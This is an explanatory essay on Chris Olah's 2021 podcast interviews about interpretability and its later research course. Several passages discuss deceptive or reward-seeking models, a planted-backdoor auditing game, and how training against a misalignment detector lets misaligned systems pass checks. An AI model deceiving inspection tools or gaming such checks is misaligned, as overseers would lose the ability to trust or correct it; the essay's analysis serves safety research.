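# Chris Olah's 2021 account of how interpretability could make AI safe

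## The two interviews and the research behind them

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how that produces their behaviour. His branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network as a mechanism made of parts and connections. In August 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a show about pressing world problems and what people can do about them, released two long interviews with him. Olah told the host, Rob Wiblin, how much of a network he and his colleagues could already understand, and how that understanding might help make far more powerful systems safe.

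The research starts from the fact that nobody knows how to write a program that classifies photographs or translates text as well as a neural network does. Instead, engineers train a network on many examples, and the training produces a working program. They can run it and count its mistakes, but it consists of millions of numbers that no person chose. Olah put the question "How do these systems accomplish these tasks?" at the centre of the first interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do such things, biologists would fight for the right to study it.

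Olah also had a practical reason to ask. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and a model can give the right answers in all of them for a bad reason.

### The episodes

The first interview, episode 107, came out on 4 August 2021. Olah had spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and had led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020. He then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which 80,000 Hours called "a new $100 million research company" in the show notes. The producer cut the episode together from several recording sessions. At least one took place months before the release, because in it Wiblin speaks of a paper from March 2021 as a couple of weeks old.

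Episode 108 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, followed on 11 August. It is mostly about Olah's career and adds little to his account of safety. In it, Olah described his research as a bet, which few others were making, that people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put in enough effort.

The episode's other relevant theme is what Olah calls research debt. He compares reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain, where everyone who gets to the top piles on more results and makes the climb longer for the next person. Olah thinks much of the height, which some scientists take pride in, comes from poor explanations, bad notation and ideas that nobody has finished digesting. He likens these to the messy code that programmers leave behind when they rush out a product. As a remedy, he helped found Distill, an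 online journal devoted to clear explanation, which also published the main papers that the first interview draws on. Research debt bears fairly directly on safety, since an explanation of a network is of limited use if only the people who found it can follow it.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has full transcripts of both episodes. The transcript of episode 107 prints "NLPs" where Olah means MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, a type of network layer).

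### Neurons, weights and circuits

After several approaches failed, Olah settled on one he called "almost stupidly simple", which was to find out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect. He and his colleagues studied InceptionV1 more than any other network. It is an image model from Google that sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog.

A neuron in such a network is a small unit that computes one number, its activation, for whatever image the network is processing. The neurons sit in layers. Each takes the activations of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

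activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here the a's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights (also called parameters) and the constant, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every image. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In an image model, the weights between two neurons usually form a small grid, such as five by five, because the earlier neuron's effect depends on where in the picture it fired.

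A feature is something the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. It may correspond to one neuron or a combination of neurons. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them, which together carry out a step of the computation.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dogs' heads. The network has two mirrored pathways across three layers, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Each pathway builds a better detector at every step from the previous one, and each inhibits the other, so strong evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. At the end, both pathways excite the same neurons, which fire for a dog's head facing either way. The grids of weights also make sense; for example, neurons that respond to a head joined to a neck do so only when the head is on the correct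 side.

The researchers were surprised that the network separates the two cases and then joins them, when it could have used something cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Their description is simplified, since some parts of heads also influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways. In 2020 the team still planned to test its theory of the circuit by editing the weights.

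### Finding what makes a neuron fire

To understand a circuit, researchers need to know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Olah compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which a reader can't understand without knowing what the variables hold. This is why researchers had often inspected the weights in a network's first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, but seldom those in later layers.

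One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that make it fire. But a neuron that fires for pictures of clocks may be responding to the round edge rather than the clock as a whole. Feature visualization avoids this problem by constructing an image for the neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how a small change to the image would raise the neuron's activation, make that change and repeat. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire. *Zoom In* uses such pictures almost as names, with an image of a car standing for a car neuron.

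In its simplest form, the procedure produces an image full of fine noise that strongly excites the neuron but resembles nothing in the world. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step suppresses much of the noise. A single picture can also mislead. One neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads until the researchers generated a deliberately varied set of pictures. All of these showed fur, but some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron was responding to fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

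### The evidence Olah had

Everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network detects edges, but many researchers doubted that later neurons detect ears or faces, and suspected that networks respond to little more than texture. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore chose a case between the two and devoted *Curve Detectors* to whether certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves.

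Feature visualization produced curves every time. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and the images that excited the neuron most were reliably curves. The results were less clear at low activations, which are far more common than high ones. Many of the images that made the neuron fire weakly contained no curve that Cammarata had noticed. With images weighted by their contribution to the neuron's output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible, since a closer look revealed faint curves in many of the images he had passed over. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could greatly change the activation.

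The stronger test was to rebuild the circuit by hand. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Olah and their co-authors worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to detect them the same way. The handmade neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Olah told Wiblin that one could even splice such a replacement into the original network. The test is demanding because an explanation that had missed something important would have produced neurons that behaved differently. But it had been passed only on a small scale. Olah put the largest carefully understood circuit at 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

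Such findings carry over to other networks to the extent that different networks form the same features and circuits, an idea Olah calls universality. Without it, researchers would have to start again with each new model. The curve detectors turned up in four image networks of different design, as did neurons that fire where fine texture on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. These neurons help to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and Olah had never heard anyone predict them.

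Olah stated the idea boldly in the interview, saying that networks were "literally learning the same weights". *Zoom In* had been more careful the year before, calling the evidence "anecdotal" and leaving open whether a few simple features were the exception or the rule. Wiblin raised the worry that networks might resemble one another because everybody trains them on similar photographs. Olah replied that networks trained on buildings and scenes, with no cats or dogs, form many of the same early features, though the later layers differ more. That supports universality for lines and curves, but the case was much weaker for anything more abstract.

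The newest evidence concerned abstraction and came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which OpenAI had announced at the start of 2021. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. According to OpenAI's account, the "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character in costume or in drawings. Neuroscientists had reported something similar in the human brain in 2005, most famously a neuron that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

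About 5 per cent of CLIP's last layer deals with geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. A researcher who only checked for expected features would have missed it. The discovery that CLIP's neurons respond to written words also led to a prediction about its behaviour. If a paper label reading "iPod" is stuck to an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod. Olah thought people overrated this trick as a safety problem, but he valued it because it showed that a claim about the inside of a network could be checked by observing how the network behaves.

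CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and could not assemble one from neurons for "California" and "city". Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. When Wiblin asked whether interpretability had yet made any system better, Olah said that researchers had used it to find causes for concern, such as CLIP neurons for pregnancy, religion and mental health that could lead to discrimination nobody was testing for. He knew of no case where researchers had then used such a finding to fix the model.

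### Hubinger's account of 2019

Olah's views on safety had been published once before, in an account by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Writing as evhub (2019), Hubinger posted *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum on 1 November. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was an interpretation, "not necessarily what he actually believes". Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in 2019, though the interview is better evidence of what he thought in 2021.

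According to Hubinger, Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Auditing means inspecting a model before releasing it and, if it has learned something dangerous, throwing it away and training another. Hubinger added that this works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The alteration might, for example, make the network label any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

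Olah also hoped that engineers would design models deliberately, from an understanding of why they work, and that trainers could correct how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. Training of the second kind may teach the model only to look right under inspection. His last idea was microscope AI, in which people learn from a model's internals instead of having it act. He wrote that Cammarata had coined the term and that the idea owed much to two other colleagues, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

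Olah is franker about the odds of success in his other comments under the post than in the post itself. Critics usually told him that image models were a special case and that his methods would fail on models that were very large, used language or made plans. Olah found the concern reasonable and could imagine his research stalling. But he pointed out that in 2013 many people had also thought it impossible to really understand image models, and he complained that the standard kept shifting. He admitted that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

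## The future Olah described in 2021

By 2021 Olah was more hopeful than he had sounded under Hubinger's post. He told 80,000 Hours that he thought his approach had perhaps a better than even chance of working on very large networks, and then called himself "slightly delusionally optimistic". He had no settled theory of how advanced AI would go wrong. His guesses about machine learning had often been mistaken, and he preferred to look inside the systems and find out. He therefore mainly described to Wiblin what people could do about dangerous systems if they understood them completely, partly or hardly at all.

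### Why testing is not enough

Olah worried that tests would miss the "unknown unknowns", the problems that nobody had thought to test for. Engineers already had a name for part of the problem, distributional shift, which means that a model receives inputs unlike those in its training data. Olah thought the term made his concern sound like a narrow technical matter. He feared that a model might do the right thing in every test because it had learned to seek reward from the people judging it, while they believed it had learned to help them. The two aims produce the same behaviour until the action that would please people is not the one that would help them.

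Olah drew a small example from the language models of the time. They would get a question wrong in one context and right when someone phrased it differently, so in some sense they had the answer all along. Olah first called this lying, and later thought "bullshit" might be more accurate. Nobody could have found the problem in smaller models, which struggled to produce anything coherent.

He expected more surprises of this kind. A model's overall error falls smoothly as the model grows, but a particular ability, such as arithmetic, can appear suddenly, so tests written for one generation of models may miss what the next can do. Olah was especially wary of social abilities. CLIP had neurons for emotions, and language models could keep track of what several people in a conversation felt and believed. He did not think the models of 2021 were deliberately manipulative, but he predicted that manipulation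 would soon become a greater problem.

### The four outcomes

Wiblin asked for a story in which interpretability heads off a failure. Olah gave him four, in descending order of success.

In the best case, people understand everything inside a transformative AI system, one powerful enough to reshape society. They could then be confident that it was not lying to or manipulating them and was really trying to help. Only this outcome fully deals with unknown unknowns, because it would rule out dangers nobody had thought to list.

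If understanding the whole system proves too hard, people might still understand a critical part of it. They might know its social reasoning well enough to see whether it is manipulating someone right now, without understanding the rest. Olah compared this to medicine, where a doctor treating a heart does not have to analyse the foot. The conclusion would cover only that part of the system, and would depend on how good the evidence was that researchers had found all of the social reasoning. Olah himself gave a reason to doubt that they would find it all when he discussed polysemantic neurons. A feature might be spread so thinly across many neurons that someone studying them one at a time would never notice it.

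Failing that, researchers might catch some problems, though not necessarily all of them. Finding one would be very informative, since the developer could scrap the system and start over. Olah called this a "mulligan", the golf term for retaking a bad shot. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the system was safe.

In the least ambitious outcome, researchers would measure how common problems are by inspecting each generation of systems on the way to the most powerful ones. They might have little confidence of catching a fault in the final system, but society would have a better idea of the risk it was taking. Researchers would need to know roughly what share of problems their tools miss, because a low count could also result from poor tools. The auditing game that Olah's team played at OpenAI suggests a way to estimate that share, because the person who plants the faults knows how many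 there are.

### What a second try is worth

Olah put no numbers on the mulligan, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 20 per cent of the systems a developer might produce are dangerous, and that a check catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 candidates, all 80 safe ones pass. The check stops 12 of the 20 dangerous ones and lets 8 through. A system that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 8/88, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of dangerous systems and c is the share of those that the check catches,

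P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The check has more than halved the risk, which is useful but far from reassuring. It would have to catch about 96 per cent of dangerous systems to bring the risk down to 1 per cent.

If the developer discards any system that fails and trains new ones until one passes, the chance that the passing system is dangerous stays at 9 per cent, because every candidate comes from the same pool. That chance changes if the developer trains systems to pass the check. If this training leaves just as many dangerous systems but cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent, 16 of the 96 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 17 per cent, and most of the check's benefit is lost.

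| Out of 100 candidates | Dangerous, caught | Dangerous, passed | Safe, passed | Risk in a system that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Check kept out of training | 12 | 8 | 80 | 9% |
| Systems trained to pass | 4 | 16 | 80 | 17% |

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) applies the same reasoning to more pessimistic numbers. In MacDermott's example, 90 per cent of systems are misaligned, meaning their aims differ from those their developers intended. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If developers retry until a system passes, that system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Training against the test probably leaves the chance at the original 10 per cent, because the example assumes that a slight change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

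MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob announces the sentence in advance on a poster, so the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it and collects the money.

MacDermott admits that real developers fall somewhere between Alice and Bob, because they use the scores of earlier systems to decide what to try next. One reader raised a more serious difficulty, that failures are probably correlated. Alignment may be easy enough that many methods work, or so hard that almost none do. In the example above, if there were a one-in-five chance that every system the developer's method produced was dangerous, retrying until one passed would leave the risk at 20 per cent, because even a method that produces only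 dangerous systems eventually gets one past an imperfect check. The developer should then respond to a failed check by changing the method.

Another contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, replying to MacDermott in *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of alignment. The contributor argues that some of these are better used in training and others better held in reserve. Developers therefore have to choose which to train on, and the choice affects Olah's 2019 plans, which used interpretability both to audit models and to train them.

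### When one miss is enough

Wiblin compared the more modest outcomes to how society handles cars, drugs and pesticides. Nobody expects inspectors to find every fault, and each one they find helps. But some people expect AI to become superintelligent so quickly that any missed error could be catastrophic. Wiblin said that "we found 80% of the problems" would not reassure them much. The 9 per cent in the example would worry them for the same reason.

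Olah replied that he still hoped to catch all the problems. He also thought that anyone who expected fast, but not extremely fast, progress should welcome whatever helped society judge the risk. Releasing a transformative system safely would take coordination, and it is hard to coordinate people around a completely abstract problem. Catching an actual system, even a fairly weak one, being manipulative or treacherous would make it much easier to persuade people to act.

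This answer is reasonable if weaker systems show the same kinds of problem as powerful ones and people have time to respond. Olah's own point about abilities that appear suddenly counts against the first condition, and very rapid progress would rule out the second. If a problem first appears in the most powerful system, the answer offers only the chance that the check catches it.

It is also unclear which evidence would persuade people. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that people will want to see something the system has done. Evidence from its internals could still help those who accept it to change their plans, and researchers could use it to test remedies. Interpretability can also show researchers what behaviour to look for. For example, CLIP's neurons for written words led OpenAI to the apple that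 the model mistook for an iPod, an error anyone can understand without knowing what a neuron is.

### Microscope AI

In a stronger version of the best of the four outcomes, people understand a system so well that they become smarter themselves. Olah had hoped for this kind of system, called microscope AI, in 2019. People usually imagine advanced AI as an agent that does things or an oracle that gives advice, but a microscope AI would be useful for the knowledge inside it.

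Hubinger, writing as evhub, uses Google Translate to explain the difference. Someone who types in a sentence and gets a translation is using the program as an oracle or a tool. Using it as a microscope would give people access to everything it has implicitly learned about languages. Developers would train a model to make predictions from a large body of data, inspect the model to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do.

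The idea depends on Olah's claim, from an earlier essay, that anyone who understands a model must also understand the data it works on. In that essay he compared a neural network to a telescope. People learn something about the telescope by looking through it, but they learn more remarkable things about the stars. The results by 2021 were modest. Olah said he had learned a lot about "silly things, like how to classify dogs".

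Safety was only part of interpretability's appeal for Olah. He could imagine a future in which AI is safe and people live happily, but are irrelevant and do not understand the world around them, which he found "kind of sad". This is a judgement about what makes a good life, and others may not share it, since most people already depend on machines they could not explain. Such an AI would differ from a car, which was Wiblin's comparison, because a curious driver can look up how an engine works, but nobody could look up the workings of an AI that no one understands.

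Olah admitted that a microscope AI would be harder to build than an agent or an oracle, and "probably less competitive". An agent can do a job itself, whereas people using a microscope have to extract its knowledge, understand it and then do the job themselves. According to evhub, Olah mostly agreed with Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about this disadvantage, and was betting mainly on other uses of interpretability. Olah saw two ways microscopes could be adopted anyway. The machine learning field might come to value understanding over test scores, or the leading group of developers might be so far ahead that it could take the slower approach for a while.

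The industry has gone the other way, including Anthropic, which Olah helped to found. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company wants its Claude models to become millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks.

### Thoughts that people cannot think

A listener asked whether a superintelligent system might be too complex for people to understand. Olah considered this a separate problem from size, which worried him more. A network could be small enough to inspect in full and still use concepts that no person can grasp.

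His answer came from *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, a talk by the interface designer Bret Victor. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that, just as dogs can smell odours that people cannot, there might be thoughts that human brains cannot think. Victor replied in the talk that people know about inaudible sounds because they built tools to detect them. A microphone and an oscilloscope turn ultrasound into a line that people can see on a screen. Olah hoped that interpretability would do the same for the ideas inside a network. Some image models were better than he was at telling dogs apart, and it encouraged him that people had already learned from them.

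The oscilloscope comparison is weaker than it looks because people already knew what a wave was and only needed help detecting it. An idea with thousands of interacting parts could be too complex for anyone to understand, even with every part on the screen. Wiblin suggested breaking such ideas into understandable pieces, though he expected this to be far more laborious than understanding a circuit that detects dogs. Olah conceded that it might be, but added that many very intelligent people think so clearly that others can follow them easily, and that a very capable network might be similar.

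Olah did not claim that interpretability tools would always be enough. He pictured a curve showing how easy networks are to interpret as they become more capable. Weak networks have muddled concepts that are hard to interpret, better networks have clearer ones, and networks beyond some level of ability have concepts too alien for people to understand. There was a little evidence for the middle of the curve. Evan Hubinger mentions that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image model, and in the interview Olah cited a paper by Jacob Hilton in which features became easier to interpret as the training data became more varied. In 2019 Olah guessed that the curve turns down at around human ability, while Hubinger suspected that it might not turn down at all if the person inspecting the network had help from other AI systems.

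Olah thought it would be "a pretty big safety win" to understand systems at the human level and somewhat above, even if researchers could not understand stronger ones. The size of that win depends on how long AI remains near that level. People who expect AI to advance past it very quickly have less reason to be reassured.

### Access to the largest models

Olah's main argument for starting a company that trains large models was that he needed access to the systems he was worried about in order to study them. He said that society would keep building larger models unless something dramatic happened, and that large models behaved so differently from small ones that the most valuable safety research would have to use large ones.

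Olah estimated that researchers who rely on other people's models are always one to three years behind the newest ones. Safety researchers at a company that trains large models, but who are not closely involved in the training, might be only six months to a year behind. They would need special software and help from the people who built the model, and it is hard to join a project while others are busy with it. University labs, many of which had only a few suitable chips, were much further behind. These figures were his guesses. Some people in AI safety feared that the most important research would be possible only at the end, on the most powerful systems, when even a year's delay could be too long.

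Olah also thought that deep learning, or machine learning with many-layered networks, might turn out to be inherently dangerous. The world would then need something as drastic as a ban on models above a certain size, and he thought only compelling evidence from large models could build support for one. He further argued that aligned AI could do a great deal about global poverty, factory farming and disease, and that missing that chance by doing without AI might be as great a failure as an AI disaster.

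One worry is that a safety company with its own large models will speed up a race to build dangerous ones. Olah said he had "a lot of sympathy" for this worry. He feared a race in which companies cut corners on safety, though he did not regard progress in AI as harmful in itself. In reply, he imagined a lab that spends 5 per cent of its effort on safety, compared with 50 per cent at Anthropic. If access to the largest models also made safety research 20 times as effective, that gain could outweigh everything else.

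The factor of 20 was a supposition, and Olah said that his belief in some such multiplier mattered most to him. He supported it with two examples, the study of CLIP's neurons and earlier research on training models from human preferences, neither of which would have been possible without access to large models. These examples show that access helps, but they don't establish the size of the multiplier.

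Olah also thought that a company's conduct could matter more than the share of effort it spends on training. He thought it made a difference whether its models were slightly smaller than the largest or bigger than anyone else's, and that a flashy demonstration might do more than a dry technical report to convince other organisations to invest huge sums.

Anthropic then had 17 employees, no office and no product, and was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on computing. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). On 19 November it completed the largest IPO in history, and investors briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

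In 2021 Olah expected any acceleration from such research to be "pretty marginal", partly because so many others were already building large models. That is much harder to believe of a company as large as Anthropic is now. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before going public, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow down at the frontier unless the whole industry does. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

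## The attempt to understand whole models, 2021 to 2026

Olah told 80,000 Hours that the problem of scale probably scared him more than any other way his research could fail. The largest circuit his team had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. He still thought the odds were slightly in his favour, and he had several ideas for closing the gap.

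### Olah's answers to the problem of size

Olah hoped that the clearer features of better models would partly offset their greater size. He also expected to find repeated patterns, which he called motifs. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, are rotated copies of one another with matching connections, so anyone who understands one more or less understands the rest. This repetition made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. Another 50-fold simplification would still leave a 70,000-fold gap to GPT-3.

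Researchers might also study larger structures. Olah had seen clusters of neurons that do similar jobs and regions where the weights follow a regular pattern, and he compared them to the tissues of a body. A map of these structures could show researchers which parts matter for safety, and they could then examine only those parts neuron by neuron. They could test any claim about a larger structure against the small circuits within it.

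If the stakes were high enough, Olah could imagine 1,000 people systematically auditing a network. Dividing GPT-3 into circuits of 50,000 parameters would give 3.5 million circuits, so each auditor would have to explain 3,500, or 70 after another 50-fold simplification. Olah's team had written two papers on just the curve detectors. Even 1,000 auditors would therefore have helped only in combination with his other ideas.

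His fallback was to have AI systems do the analysis. He preferred people to understand things themselves, and he was nervous about combining two immature sets of ideas.

Wiblin pointed out that neuroscientists had studied the brain for decades without figuring out how it works. Olah replied that his field had large advantages. Neuroscientists can record only a few neurons at a time, whereas he could see every neuron and weight in an artificial network. An image network also applies the same detector at every position in the picture, so it might have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than a comparable piece of brain.

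Olah had only just started on language models in 2021, and some critics doubted that the method would work on language at all, but "induction heads" soon provided a good example. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) describes them as components that find an earlier passage similar to the current one and predict that whatever followed it will come next. They appear during training at the same time as a visible bump in the graph of the model's error. A mechanism that researchers had found by studying individual parts therefore explained something about the behaviour of the whole model.

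### Polysemanticity and superposition

Besides size, another obstacle was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and people's names. Olah told Wiblin that nobody knew why this happened. One theory was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts they could use. A larger network might not solve the problem, because it could also use more concepts.

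That theory became known as the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

A network with two neurons shows how this could work. Any pair of activations is a point in a plane, with one neuron's activation on each axis. If every feature had its own neuron, the network could represent only two features. Suppose instead that it represents five features as directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. The first neuron responds positively to three of the five, so it looks polysemantic.

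Later neurons can read a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are:

- 1 for the active feature
- cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its two neighbours
- cos 144°, or about −0.81, for each of the other two

A later neuron that filters out values up to 0.31 gives the right answer. The scheme fails when two non-neighbouring features are active together. Each of them then reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network treats the inactive feature as present.

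Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each of the five is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on only about one input in a thousand. The network can represent three extra features, but it occasionally makes a mistake.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. The researchers trained the networks on artificial data whose features they knew. When the features were always active, a network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As the features became active less often, it stored more, eventually fitting five into two dimensions. The features formed pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The researchers warned that some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably peculiar to the toy model.

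In his 2023 talk Olah said the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition. If the hypothesis was right, the network researchers could see was a larger, sparser network folded on itself. Until they could unfold it, an unknown behaviour might suddenly appear. Olah's essay *Interpretability Dreams*, published a few months later, treated a solution to superposition as the foundation for everything else he hoped for, including the study of larger structures and, eventually, confidence that a model is safe.

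### Unfolding the network

The main tool for unfolding a network is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large set. Researchers first run the model on a great deal of text and record the activations at one point inside it. For each list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then uses f to reconstruct x:

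f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E, D, b and c are numbers set by training, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the example with two neurons, activations of 0.31 and 0.95 could come from two features, one for each neuron, with a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26, or from a single feature at 72°, with a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours the single feature. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature, and often turn it up or down to see how the model's behaviour changes.

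Anthropic applied the method to steadily larger models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to understand than the neurons. Replacing the neurons' activations with a reconstruction built from the features harmed the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the neurons would have. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found up to 34 million features at one point in the middle of the model, including a famous one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

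In 2025 Anthropic moved from studying features to studying circuits. Its researchers used 30 million features to build a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how these features affected one another as the model answered a particular prompt. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, each explanation covered only one answer to one prompt and left out much of the mechanism.

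The unexplained part may matter more than these percentages suggest. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit that runs through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could do more damage. The researcher Leo Gao basically agreed, and added that the reconstructions look better than they are when the damage they cause is compared with the damage from deleting activations altogether.

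It is also hard to know whether a feature that makes sense to people is one the model uses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. Sparse autoencoders also treat every feature as a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated geometry, though sparse methods can still find structure in them.

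### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits research, argued that much of this effort had rested on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and the rest of the field misread the early evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first unfolding the network.

One piece of evidence was a circuit in *Zoom In* where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another piece of evidence was the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks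 it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that are now standard, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained network were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together instead.

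*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out that if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a network with too few neurons can instead learn fewer, broader features. The retrained image models seem to have done this, though that does not prove that language models do the same.

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole" because it can have a separate job. He estimates that:

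- about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs
- 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood

In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and a new idea of what counts as related. He thinks neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

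People can find a connection between almost any two things once they look for one, and they can also miss a real one. A discussion under the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, a measure from physics that rises in many situations that look unrelated. A neuron that tracked entropy would seem polysemantic to anyone who had never heard of it. A figure such as 90 per cent therefore depends partly on who is judging. Cammarata says this too, and notes that the figure also changes with how many weak activations one counts. Weak activations had already been the unclear part of the evidence for curve detectors in 2020.

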